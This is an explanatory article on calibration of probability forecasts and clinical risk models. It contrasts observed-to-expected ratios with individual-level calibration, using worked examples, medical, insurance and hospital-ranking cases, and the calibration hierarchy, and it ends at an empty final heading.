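# Observed-to-expected calibration and individual-level calibration in probability forecasts and risk models

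## Probability forecasts, fitted risk models and two senses of calibration

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that may or may not happen, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 7% chance that a patient dies within a month of a heart attack. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the number was right, since some people whose risk really is 7% do die. With many cases, though, we can add up the probabilities to get an expected number of events and compare it with the number that occurred. Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and event rates. It differs from discrimination, which concerns only whether people who go on to have the event were given higher probabilities than those who do not.

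In medicine, most such forecasts come from risk models, which are formulas that turn a person's known characteristics (the predictors) into a probability. For example, doctors in the United Kingdom use QRISK to estimate a person's 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A model's forecasts for a group can add up to the right number of events and still be wrong for most of the people in it.

### How a risk model produces a probability

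In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 800 lack some risk factor and have a true risk of 5%, while the other 200 have the factor and a true risk of 30%. The expected number of events is 40 in the first group and 60 in the second, for a total of 100. Because the example is hypothetical, we know the true risks and can compare predictions with them.

The standard tool for estimating such risks is logistic regression, which Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, write as

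$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p .$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the event and the $x$'s are the predictor values. The sum $\eta$ is the linear predictor. Its first term, the intercept $\beta_0$, sets the risk of someone whose predictors are all zero, and each of the other $\beta$'s is the coefficient of one predictor. The linear predictor is also the log-odds of the event, the natural logarithm of $\pi/(1-\pi)$. This scale is convenient because log-odds can take any value, so the probability stays between 0 and 1 however large the sum gets.

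The model for the 1,000 people needs only one predictor, $x$, which is 1 for those with the risk factor and 0 for the rest. The true intercept is −2.94, which corresponds to a risk of 5%, and the true coefficient is 2.10. Having the factor adds 2.10 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about eight and raises the risk from 5% to 30%.

A researcher has to estimate the intercept and coefficient from development data, a set of past cases with known outcomes, usually by maximum likelihood. For any candidate pair of values, the model gives a probability to each recorded outcome. If a person's predicted risk is 40%, for example, the recorded outcome has probability 0.4 if the event happened and 0.6 if it didn't. Multiplying these probabilities across everyone gives the probability of the whole set of outcomes under that pair. Maximum likelihood picks the pair with the largest product.

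Suppose the researcher has records on only 100 people from this population, 80 without the risk factor and 20 with it. On average there would be four events in the larger group and six in the smaller, but by chance there are two and eight. Neither count is unusual. Exactly two events in 80 people at 5% risk occurs in about one sample in seven, and exactly eight in 20 at 30% in about one in nine. With one yes/no predictor, maximum likelihood reproduces the event rate in each group, so the estimated risks are 2/80, or 2.5%, and 8/20, or 40%. Both estimates are wrong, but the records are about three times as probable under the estimated coefficients as under the true ones. The model was fitted correctly, and the error comes from chance variation in the 100 records.

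A plug-in prediction is the probability a researcher gets by putting the estimated coefficients into the formula for a new patient. It treats one best estimate as though it were the truth. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) give a medical example in *Progression to the mean*, using 500 patients from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments. Only 27 of the 500 had died within 30 days. For Sam, an illustrative 61-year-old patient, the plug-in prediction from maximum likelihood was a 3.2% risk of death, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.5%. A doctor given only the 3.2% figure wouldn't know how uncertain it was.

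The researcher's 100 records contain ten events, and the fitted risks for those 100 people also add up to ten ($80 \times 0.025 + 20 \times 0.40$). Sadatsafavi and Riley note that unpenalised logistic regression guarantees this match in the development data. The match may not hold in new data, meaning the later cases on which people use or test the model. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, report that mismatches between average predicted risk and event rate are common when a model is used in a different hospital, region or period.

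### Two definitions

The observed-to-expected ratio, O/E, compares totals. Write $y_i = 1$ if person $i$ had the event and 0 if not, and $\hat{\pi}_i$ for that person's predicted probability. Then

$$\text{O/E} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i \hat{\pi}_i}.$$

An observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1 means that the number of events expected from the forecasts equals the number that occurred. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts were too low in total, and a ratio below 1 means that they were too high. Some papers report the inverse, E/O.

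ADNEX is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it to data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) checked it on 894 women recruited later, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The O/E was 1.23, so the model's probabilities added up to only about 353. A plot of predictions against outcomes showed that the total was too low because the predicted risks were too low across nearly the whole range.

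Individual-level calibration asks for more. Each predicted probability has to equal the true event rate among people with the same predictor values:

$$\hat{\pi}_i = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid x_i) \quad \text{for every } i .$$

This is the strictest of four levels of calibration that medical statisticians distinguish, and the same guidance paper on ADNEX calls it practically unachievable.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a person belongs to many groups, and that the person's risk depends on which group is chosen. This is the reference class problem. In the example, a forecaster who cannot tell who has the risk factor has one group of 1,000 people with an event rate of 10%, so for that forecaster 10% is the right probability for everybody. Once the risk factor is available as a predictor, 10% is wrong. "True risk"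 therefore always means the true event rate given a stated list of predictors.

### Three forecasts for the same 1,000 people

Three forecasters, all of whom can see the risk factor, issue probabilities for the 1,000 people. Forecast A ignores the factor and gives everyone 10%. Forecast B is the plug-in prediction from the unlucky sample of 100 records. Forecast C's two probabilities are both slightly closer to the overall rate than the true risks are. The last column gives the mean squared error against the true risks $\pi_i$, which is the average of $(\hat{\pi}_i - \pi_i)^2$ over all 1,000 people. The O/E column uses exactly 100 events, the number the true risks imply.

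| | 800 people (true risk 5%) | 200 people (true risk 30%) | Events implied | O/E | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 10% | 10% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Forecast B | 2.5% | 40% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.0025 |
| Forecast C | 6% | 28% | 104 | 0.96 | 0.00016 |

Forecasts A and B predict the correct total number of events because their errors cancel. Forecast A is five percentage points too high for 800 people, which adds 40 expected events, and 20 points too low for the other 200, which subtracts 40. Forecast B predicts 20 too few events in the larger group and 20 too many in the smaller. Forecast C is one point too high for the 800, which adds eight events, and two points too low for the 200, which subtracts four, so its total is four too high. C has the worst O/E ratio of the three, but it is closer than A or B to the true risk for every one of the 1,000 people, and its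 mean squared error is about a sixteenth of B's.

O/E does not measure any of this, because it depends on the sum of the errors, and positive errors offset negative ones. Squared errors cannot offset each other. Which measure matters depends on how the forecast is used. A hospital that only wants to know how many beds to set aside could use Forecast A, but a doctor choosing whom to treat could not, because it gives everyone the same number.

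### Why the individual errors are hard to see

The last column of the table is a luxury of invented examples. Real data contain outcomes, and an outcome is 0 or 1, never 30%. A forecaster can still compute squared error against the outcomes, and for a person with true risk $\pi$ and predicted risk $\hat{\pi}$ Sadatsafavi and Riley give its expected value as $\pi(1-\hat{\pi})^2 + (1-\pi)\hat{\pi}^2$. A line of algebra turns this into

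$$(\hat{\pi} - \pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi).$$

The first term is the error of interest. The second is the randomness of the event, which no forecast can remove and which averages 0.080 in the example. The expected scores are therefore 0.090 for Forecast A, 0.0825 for B and about 0.0802 for C, and even the true risks would score 0.080. The gaps between the forecasts are much smaller here than in the table. With 1,000 people, B would score better than C by chance about 7% of the time. C's surplus of four events would be even harder to detect, because the observed count typically differs from 100 by about nine.

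Researchers mostly get around this by simulating patients whose true risks they set themselves. Pavlou and colleagues state that the average gap between predicted and true probabilities can only be computed this way. A recent simulation by Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, bears directly on Forecast B. The reference method was a variant of logistic regression whose average predicted risk equals the event rate in the development data by design. The eight main settings had a 10% event rate and 200 or 500 patients in the development data. The method's predictions were too extreme in seven of these settings, even though the total number of events it predicted in the development data was correct in all eight.

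Data on real patients can also show how much estimates from equally respectable models differ for the same person. Barreñada and colleagues took 100 women with ovarian tumours and estimated each one's risk of cancer with 100 models, identical in design but fitted to different random samples of 400 patients from a large synthetic dataset modelled on real records. On average, the middle 95% of a woman's estimates spanned 22 percentage points, although calibration and discrimination for the whole group stayed fairly stable. With samples of 10,000 the span shrank to four points, but it was 39 points when the models also differed in type, in how they defined the predictors and in which hospital supplied the data. There is no true risk here to compare the estimates with, so the spans measure disagreement rather than error. Still, if two models given the same predictors put the same woman's risk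 20 points apart, at least one of them is wrong by at least 10 points.

### Who has to care, and the question

Doctors and patients depend on the probability predicted for the individual patient. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) give the example of couples considering in vitro fertilisation, for whom an overestimated chance of a live birth means false hope and treatment with side effects. They also compare two British models of cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2–2011, which was well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206, although it was very slightly better at ranking patients by risk.

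If an insurer's premiums add up to less than its claims, it loses money however fairly it has divided the bill among its customers. Actuaries therefore value the balance property, which *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) defines as equality between the total price under the fitted model and the total loss in the data used to fit it. But an insurer also has to set a price for each customer, and a flat price for everyone, the insurance equivalent of Forecast A, has the balance property too. People who forecast elections or wars are in a similar position, because some users may add up their probabilities and others may act on individual ones.

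If every probability equals the true risk, the probabilities add up to the expected number of events, so individual-level calibration implies a correct total apart from chance. The table shows that a correct total does not imply individual-level calibration. The two definitions are compatible, since a forecast of 5% and 30% would satisfy both. Any conflict must arise because forecasters estimate risks from limited data, and a method that improves the individual estimates may make their sum less accurate.

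Sadatsafavi and Riley suggest that something like this happens. They recommend replacing the plug-in prediction with the posterior mean, which averages the predicted probabilities over all plausible coefficients, and they write that "in some sense" it "trades exact O/E preservation for improved individual-level prediction". Forecast C looks like the result of such a trade, since it predicts four events too many but gives everyone a better probability. It is less clear whether a forecaster with a finite amount of data must choose between right totals and right individual probabilities.

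## What the observed-to-expected ratio measures and who relies on it

It is much easier to check whether a model predicts the right total number of events than whether it gives each case the right probability. The O/E ratio is the observed total divided by the predicted total. Because both totals cover the same cases, it also equals the observed event rate divided by the average predicted risk. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the observed rate was 48.5% and the average predicted risk was about 39.5%, which gives an O/E of 1.23, or 23% more cancers than predicted.

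Some papers, including several on cancer risk, report the inverse, E/O, for which values below 1 mean that the forecasts were too low. ADNEX's E/O would be 0.81. A model that predicts half the events that occur has an O/E of 2 and an E/O of 0.5, which are different distances from 1. Their logarithms, 0.69 and −0.69, are equally far from 0, which is one reason statisticians work with ln(O/E).

### The same error in log-odds

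Another measure of the error in the total is the calibration intercept. A researcher takes the log-odds of every predicted probability $\hat{\pi}_i$ and fits a logistic regression that adds one constant, $a$, for everybody:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} = a + \ln\frac{\hat{\pi}_i}{1-\hat{\pi}_i} .$$

Adding the fitted $a$ to everyone's log-odds makes the predicted total equal the observed total. The fitted value is zero if the totals already agree and positive if the predicted total was too low.

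For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report an intercept of 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.01. (The model's E/O is also 0.81, by coincidence.) Adding 0.81 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.25, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes 20%, 50% becomes 69%, and 90% becomes 95%. Because the correction roughly doubles low risks but barely changes high ones, an O/E of 1.23 doesn't mean that each woman's risk should rise by 23%, which would put any prediction above 81% over 100%.

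When events are rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so the intercept is close to ln(O/E). ADNEX is far from that case, since its ln(O/E) is only ln(1.23) = 0.21. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (2021), Riley, Debray and colleagues prefer O/E to the intercept because O/E is easier to interpret.

### How precise the ratio is

The number of events varies by chance, so O/E does too. Riley and colleagues give an approximate standard error for its logarithm, with $O$ events among $N$ cases:

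$$\text{SE}\big(\ln(\text{O/E})\big) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 - O/N}{O}} .$$

The formula comes from the binomial distribution. If each of $N$ cases has the event with probability $\phi$, the count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N\phi(1-\phi)}$. Dividing this by the mean count, $N\phi$, gives the approximate standard deviation of the count's logarithm, which simplifies to the expression above.

With 100 events in 1,000 cases, the standard error of ln(O/E) is $\sqrt{0.9/100}$, or 0.095. If the forecasts also add up to 100, ln(O/E) is zero and its 95% interval runs from −0.186 to 0.186. The corresponding interval for O/E is about 0.83 to 1.20. A test of this size could easily miss a forecast total that was 10% too low.

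*Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* points out that the formula treats the expected number as fixed. This can make the interval slightly too wide. For ADNEX, the formula gives 1.15 to 1.32, whereas Van Calster and colleagues report 1.17 to 1.29. They used the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the 894 women and recalculates both totals each time. Samples with more cancers usually have higher predicted risks too, so the two totals rise together and their ratio varies less.

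A few hundred events are enough for a usable estimate of O/E. Riley and colleagues calculate that if half of all cases have the event, 385 people, about 193 of them with the event, give an interval from roughly 0.905 to 1.105. At a 10% event rate, the same formula requires about 346 events among 3,460 people. More detailed assessments of calibration require more data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) planned a new test of a model that predicts which patients admitted to hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They needed 182 events to estimate O/E and 408 to estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough.

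They also simulated 100 small tests of the same model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, and made the predictions correct by construction. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated event rate still ranged from about zero to 30%. An O/E from a sample of that size would have a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 1.25, which is wide but still informative. The ratio is popular partly because researchers can use it to check the predicted total number of events even when a study is too small to check any particular range of risk.

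The interval covers only chance variation in one set of data. A meta-analysis, *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, pooled results from several settings. The model with the best average O/E had a ratio of 0.96, but the 95% prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.21 to 4.28. A hospital adopting that model could therefore have seen anywhere from about a fifth to about four times the number of deaths the model predicted.

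### Errors that cancel

Forecasts A and B from the 1,000-person example both have an O/E of exactly 1 and a calibration intercept of zero, but their ratios differ from 1 when calculated separately for people with and without the risk factor. Forecast A, which gives everyone 10%, has an O/E of 0.5 among the 800 people without the factor (40 events against 80 expected) and 3.0 among the 200 with it (60 against 20). Forecast B, which gives 2.5% to people without the factor and 40% to those with it, has ratios of 2.0 and 0.75.

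Even with data on a million people in the same proportions, the 95% interval for Forecast A's overall O/E would be about 0.994 to 1.006, and the forecast would still be wrong for every person.

Real models also have errors in opposite directions. In *Risk Prediction for Breast, Endometrial, and Ovarian Cancer in White Women*, Pfeiffer, Park and colleagues (2013) tested a model of endometrial cancer (cancer of the womb lining) on women in the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running American cohort. The results below are grouped by length of menopausal hormone therapy and converted here from E/O to O/E.

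| Hormone therapy | Cancers observed | Cancers expected | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 304 | 388 | 0.78 |
| 1–9 years | 186 | 228 | 0.82 |
| 10 years or more | 42 | 21 | 2.0 |
| All women | 532 | 637 | 0.84 |

The model predicted 126 cancers too many among women with less than ten years of therapy and 21 too few among the long-term users. The overall ratio reflects only the net surplus of 105. Someone who saw only the bottom row might scale every prediction down by a sixth. That would correct the total but lower the expected number among long-term users from 21 to about 18, when 42 of them developed cancer.

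### Errors that show up in the total

O/E is good at detecting a change in the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. If everyone's risk is higher than the model predicts, or everyone's is lower, the individual errors have the same sign and cannot cancel.

A different endometrial cancer model (Shi, Kraft and colleagues, 2023, *Risk prediction models for endometrial cancer*) had an E/O of 0.55 in the Nurses' Health Study. It predicted about 385 cancers, and 700 women developed one. The E/O was 1.09 in a second cohort of nurses, Nurses' Health Study II, and 1.04 in a large cancer screening trial. The corresponding O/E ratios are 1.82, 0.92 and 0.96. The model ranked women by risk about equally well in all three groups, though slightly worse in the screening trial than in the first cohort, where it underpredicted the number of cancers by almost half.

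The likely explanation is how Shi and colleagues built the model. They estimated from 19 case–control studies how much each risk factor multiplies a woman's risk. To turn those multipliers into probabilities, they needed a baseline rate for women without the risk factors, but national cancer rates average over women with and without them. They therefore used a national health survey to estimate how common the factors were. If the surveyed women had more risk factors than the women in the cohort, the baseline would be too low, and so would every prediction. The earliest survey with all the necessary questions dated from 1999–2000, while follow-up in the first nurses' cohort typically began in 1986. The dates matched much better in the other two groups. Shi and colleagues offer this mismatch as a possible cause but did not test it directly.

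Researchers can also shift the base rate by accident when they choose a sample. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested BOADICEA, a breast cancer model, on a Dutch population cohort and found an O/E of 1.69. They then drew samples that kept the women who developed cancer and only a few of those who did not, as researchers do to save money on expensive measurements. In these samples the same model had an O/E of 18.38. Weighting each woman by the inverse of her chance of selection brought it back to 1.68. The model's score for ranking women fell only from 0.65 to 0.61 in the unweighted samples, so someone who checked only the ranking would have seen little sign of the problem.

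An O/E ratio therefore describes a model in a particular population. Shi and colleagues note that the model tested by Pfeiffer and colleagues predicted 1.20 times as many cancers as occurred among American nurses and 2.4 times as many as occurred in a European cohort. If a model's only error is a uniform shift in log-odds, adding the calibration intercept to everyone's log-odds corrects the individual predictions as well as the total.

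### Insurers

Actuaries start from the pure premium, which is a customer's expected claim cost before the insurer adds expenses and the cost of capital. Charpentier, Denuit and Trufin (2021), in *Autocalibration and Tweedie-Dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning*, argue that total pure premiums should match total claims as closely as possible, so that the insurer can pay all claims without a surplus or a deficit.

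They trace a stricter requirement to North American actuaries in the 1960s, who wanted premiums to match past claims both in total and within each class of customer, such as each age group. Standard regression models later became popular with actuaries partly because they automatically produce both matches in the data used to fit them. Newer machine-learning methods often don't do this. Charpentier and colleagues report that the predictions of boosted trees and neural networks generally add up to well below total claims, even in their own training data.

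The class totals matter because customers can leave. Suppose the 1,000 people in the example buy insurance against an event that costs £1,000, and the insurer charges everyone £100, following Forecast A. Premiums and expected claims are both £100,000. But the 800 people without the risk factor have expected claims of only £50 each on average, so a rival can offer them cover for £60 and still make money. If 400 of these people switch, the first insurer collects £60,000 and can expect to pay £80,000, because the £100 price matched average expected claims only for the original mix of customers.

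An insurer can correct the overall total by adjusting the model's intercept, but Charpentier and colleagues point out that this does not restore balance within classes. Even if the totals are right for every age group and for each sex, they can be wrong for combinations of the two. Young men could pay too little and young women too much, with the reverse among older customers, and the totals for young, older, male and female customers would still be right.

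### Hospitals compared by their deaths

Health authorities use the same ratio to compare hospitals. They divide the number of deaths at a hospital by the expected number, which is the sum of its patients' predicted risks of death, and call the result the standardised mortality ratio. According to *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, a study using Dutch data, hospital boards, inspectors, the media and the public rely on it in a growing number of countries.

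Inspectors comparing hospitals calculate O/E the same way researchers do when testing a risk model. In a test, an O/E of 1.2 counts against the model, but inspectors take the model as correct and count the ratio against the hospital, so any error in the predicted risks becomes an error in the hospital's grade.

Such errors can change how hospitals rank. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, a formal analysis, found that changing the expected death rates for different types of patient can reverse the ranks of two hospitals, even when one has unambiguously better actual death rates. For example, suppose the national death rates are 5% for low-risk patients and 30% for high-risk patients, with four low-risk patients for every high-risk one. North Hospital has 800 low-risk and 200 high-risk patients, who die at exactly the national rates. South Hospital has 600 low-risk and 400 high-risk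 patients, with lower death rates of 4% and 27%. Now suppose the risk model's predictions are too close to the average, at 7.5% and 20%. Its predicted national total is still correct because the average risk is 10% either way.

| | Deaths | Expected, true national rates | O/E | Expected, timid model | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| South | 132 | 150 | 0.88 | 125 | 1.06 |

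South has 12% fewer deaths than expected under the true rates, but under the timid model it has 6% more and ranks below North. The model's errors cancel over the whole country and at North, which has the national mix of patients. They don't cancel at South, which treats twice as many high-risk patients. The model would therefore make hospitals that take the sickest patients look worse than they are.

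Real hospital rankings depend heavily on the risk model. *Hospital-onset bacteremia and fungemia* compared 267 hospitals on bloodstream infections that began during a hospital stay. One hospital was around the 95th percentile for its raw infection rate, where a higher percentile means more infections. A simple risk model moved it to between the 56th and 60th percentiles, slightly worse than the middle, and a more complex one moved it to between the 41st and 45th, slightly better. The comparison doesn't establish which model was right.

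A model can also work less well for some hospitals than for others. *Assessment of hospital performance with a case-mix standardized mortality model* covered 468 Japanese hospitals, and its model was noticeably worse at ranking patients by risk in 22 of them. These 22 were more often specialised hospitals or had convalescent wards. Their observed death rates tended to differ from the expected rates, higher at some and lower at others, so an unusual ratio at one of them may have been due more to the model than to the care.

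### Planners of beds and budgets

Individual errors that cancel out don't matter to a planner who needs only the total, but a model developed elsewhere may get the total wrong. In *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested three models from one American children's hospital at 47 other hospitals. The model for children with a recent earlier stay was adequately calibrated at only three of them, and each of the other two models at nine. Some of these failures may have been small, because the researchers used significance tests, which can detect slight miscalibration in samples as large as a typical hospital's 16,000 or so discharges. But readmission rates differed considerably. Among infants under six months, 11.1% returned within 30 days at the original hospital and 7.6% at the others. A planner who applied the original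 rate to 1,000 discharged infants would prepare for 111 readmissions, when the average elsewhere was 76.

The number of patients varies by chance around even a correct expected total, so a hospital that reserved exactly 100 beds for the 1,000 people in the example would run short almost half the time. Planners also need correct subtotals when resources are not interchangeable. If patients from the group of 200 with the risk factor needed intensive care beds and the other patients needed ordinary beds, a hospital using Forecast A would reserve 20 intensive care beds for about 60 patients.

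## What it means for an individual probability to be calibrated

Forecast A meets the most common definition of a calibrated forecast, because it gives everyone a probability of 10% and 10% of them have the event. Yet it would leave a hospital with 20 intensive care beds for 60 patients. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

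### The four levels

Mean calibration requires only an O/E of 1, and researchers test it with that ratio or the calibration intercept. Forecast B meets this requirement, but its predictions are too low for people at low risk and too high for people at high risk.

Weak calibration rules that out. A researcher fits a logistic regression to the outcomes in new data, with the log-odds of the predictions as the only predictor:

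$$\ln\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} = a + b\,\ln\frac{\hat{\pi}_i}{1-\hat{\pi}_i} .$$

The coefficient $b$ is the calibration slope, and weak calibration requires $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. (The calibration intercept in the previous section is the value of $a$ when $b$ is fixed at 1.) A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Forecast B's two predictions are 3.26 apart in log-odds, while the true risks are 2.10 apart, so its slope is 2.10/3.26, or 0.64. Forecast C's predictions are 1.81 apart, so its slope is 1.16.

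Either the slope or the total can be wrong when the other is right. ADNEX underpredicted the number of cancers by a wide margin, but its slope was 0.93 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predictions was about right. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of coronary artery disease for which both were wrong. Its developers used 5,677 patients from 18 centres, and other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so the predictions were too extreme and too high on average, even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than in the development data (31%).

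A model can have a perfect intercept and slope and still be wrong at every level of predicted risk. Here is an invented example:

| People | Predicted risk | Events expected | Events observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 95 |

Both totals are 150. The five extra events at the bottom lower the fitted slope and the five extra at the top raise it by the same amount, so $a$ is exactly 0 and $b$ is exactly 1.

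This can happen when a model has the wrong form. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a logistic regression that used the biomarker's raw value. The calibration intercept and slope were perfect in the development data, as they always are for a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, but the predicted risks did not match the event rates. Leaving out a strong interaction between two predictors had the same effect.

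Moderate calibration is the common definition that Forecast A meets. Among people with the same predicted risk, the event rate has to equal that risk:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat{\pi} = p) = p \quad \text{for every predicted value } p .$$

If a model gives each of 400 people a 25% risk of an event, about 100 of them should have it. Researchers test this with a calibration curve, described below.

Forecast A is an extreme case of a forecast that is moderately but not strongly calibrated, because it makes no distinctions. A forecast that makes many distinctions can have the same problem. In another simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the model exaggerated the effects of two predictors and understated those of two others. These errors averaged out among patients with the same predicted risk, so the calibration curve was perfect, but the event rates for particular combinations of predictors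 fell above and below it.

Individual-level calibration, also called strong calibration, means that $\hat{\pi}(x) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid x)$ for every combination of predictor values $x$. *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) distinguishes it from moderate calibration by the information conditioned on. A moderately calibrated forecast gives the correct probability conditional on the forecast itself, while a strongly calibrated one gives the correct probability conditional on everything the forecaster knew.

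The levels rank requirements, and a forecast that meets more of them can still have larger individual errors. Forecast A meets the first three levels. Forecast C meets none of those three, because its total is 4% too high and its slope is 1.16, but it is closer than A to the true risk for each of the 1,000 people. A forecaster who cares about individual probabilities therefore needs to know how large the errors are, as well as which tests a forecast passes.

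### Calibration curves

A calibration curve plots the event rate against the predicted risk. If a model is moderately calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal. Forecast A gives a single point on the diagonal, at 10%. Forecast B gives two points, one above the diagonal (predicted 2.5%, observed 5%) and one below it (predicted 40%, observed 30%), which is the usual pattern when predictions are too extreme.

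Most models give nearly every patient a different prediction, so researchers have to pool patients with similar predictions. They can divide patients by predicted risk into ten groups of equal size and plot each group's event rate against its average prediction. The result depends on the boundaries between groups, and patients with quite different predictions may share a group. A smoother such as loess avoids fixed groups by estimating the event rate at each predicted risk from the patients with the nearest predictions.

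Estimating a calibration curve takes a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 people with the event and 100 without it to estimate the intercept and slope, and 200 of each for a flexible curve. In their simulations, a model fitted to 10,000 patients had a calibration slope of 0.75 when they tested it on 100 new patients and 1.00 when they tested it on 10,000.

Several measures reduce the curve to one number. The integrated calibration index is the average distance between each person's prediction and the curve. It is zero for Forecast A, 4 percentage points for B and 1.2 points for C. Such an index does not show the direction of the errors, and a model may overestimate some risks and underestimate others. In their guidance paper on ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat the plot with its confidence intervals as the main tool. They advise against the older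 Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which gives a p-value but not the size or direction of the errors.

Each of the first three levels also corresponds to a way of repairing a model. Adding a constant to everyone's log-odds restores mean calibration, and rescaling the log-odds as well restores weak calibration. Re-estimating all the coefficients should usually achieve moderate calibration, though the researcher may also have to reconsider the shape of each predictor's effect. Rescaling Forecast B's log-odds would give exactly 5% and 30%, but only because the example has a single yes/no predictor. With more predictors, the errors in their coefficients differ, so no single scaling factor corrects them all.

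### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the usual name for the average squared error of predictions against outcomes. Suppose that $n_k$ people receive the prediction $p_k$, that their event rate is $o_k$, and that the overall event rate is $\bar{o}$. The score then splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

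Reliability is the average squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much event rates differ between people with different predictions. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. With event rates equal to the true risks, the example gives:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
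|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Forecast B | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.0825 |
| Forecast C | 0.00016 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.0802 |

Forecast A has perfect reliability and the worst score. B and C have the same resolution because both separate people with the risk factor from people without it. They differ only in how closely their probabilities match the event rates in the two groups. Tsyplakov shows that among moderately calibrated forecasts, the one with the best expected score is the sharpest, meaning the one whose probabilities are furthest from the overall rate.

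Machine-learning researchers use the term grouping loss for the error that remains when people with the same predicted risk have different true risks. Forecast A's grouping loss is 0.010, the average squared difference between 10% and the true risks. This accounts for all of A's individual error. A calibration curve cannot reveal grouping loss. Low resolution may be a sign of it, but may only mean that the event is hard to predict. The best evidence of grouping loss is another forecast with a better score.

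Tsyplakov constructs a series of numbers in which each number largely determines the next, through a formula so scrambled that the series looks random. A forecaster who ignored the earlier numbers would pass standard calibration tests. Someone who knew the formula would make far better forecasts and get better average scores.

### Why strong calibration cannot be checked directly

Checking strong calibration requires comparing the predicted risk with the event rate for every combination of predictor values. The simulations by Van Calster and colleagues used four predictors with three values each, which makes 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations occurred only once, and the "event rate" for a single patient is either 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients, each combination has about 123, and the 95% interval for an event rate near 50% still extends about 9 percentage points either way.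 The event rates were close to the predicted risks for all combinations only when the simulation used 10 million patients to fit the model and another 10 million to test it.

Twenty yes/no predictors have more than a million possible combinations, and with a continuous predictor such as a blood test result, almost every patient is unique. Researchers can compare predicted and observed totals in subgroups, such as women before and after menopause for the ADNEX model, but finer subgroups soon have too few patients for a reliable comparison.

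More data do not solve the problem if predictor values never repeat. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe two worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose half the days at random before the start of time, made rain certain on those days and ruled it out on the rest. Each date occurs only once, so weather records cannot show which world we are in. Yet a daily forecast of 50% is exactly right in the first world and off by 50 percentage points every day in the second.

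Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove a general limit on testing individual calibration for forecasts of quantities, such as a crime rate. Suppose a forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same predictor values and has some chance of passing a given test on a finite dataset. If predictor values never repeat, there is another possible distribution of the data under which the forecasts are badly miscalibrated for practically everyone and pass the test at least as often. So no method of fitting a model can guarantee individual calibration without further assumptions.

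In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) concludes that confidence intervals for the individual probabilities of yes/no events cannot become narrower than a certain width, however large the sample, if they must be valid without any assumptions.

These results do not apply to models that make strong enough assumptions, such as logistic regression. It assumes that each predictor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so patients who differ from Sam still provide information about Sam's risk. That is why 500 patients could give an interval as narrow as 1.1% to 8.5%. The interval does not account for the chance that the formula is wrong.

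### Randomised forecasts and overlapping groups

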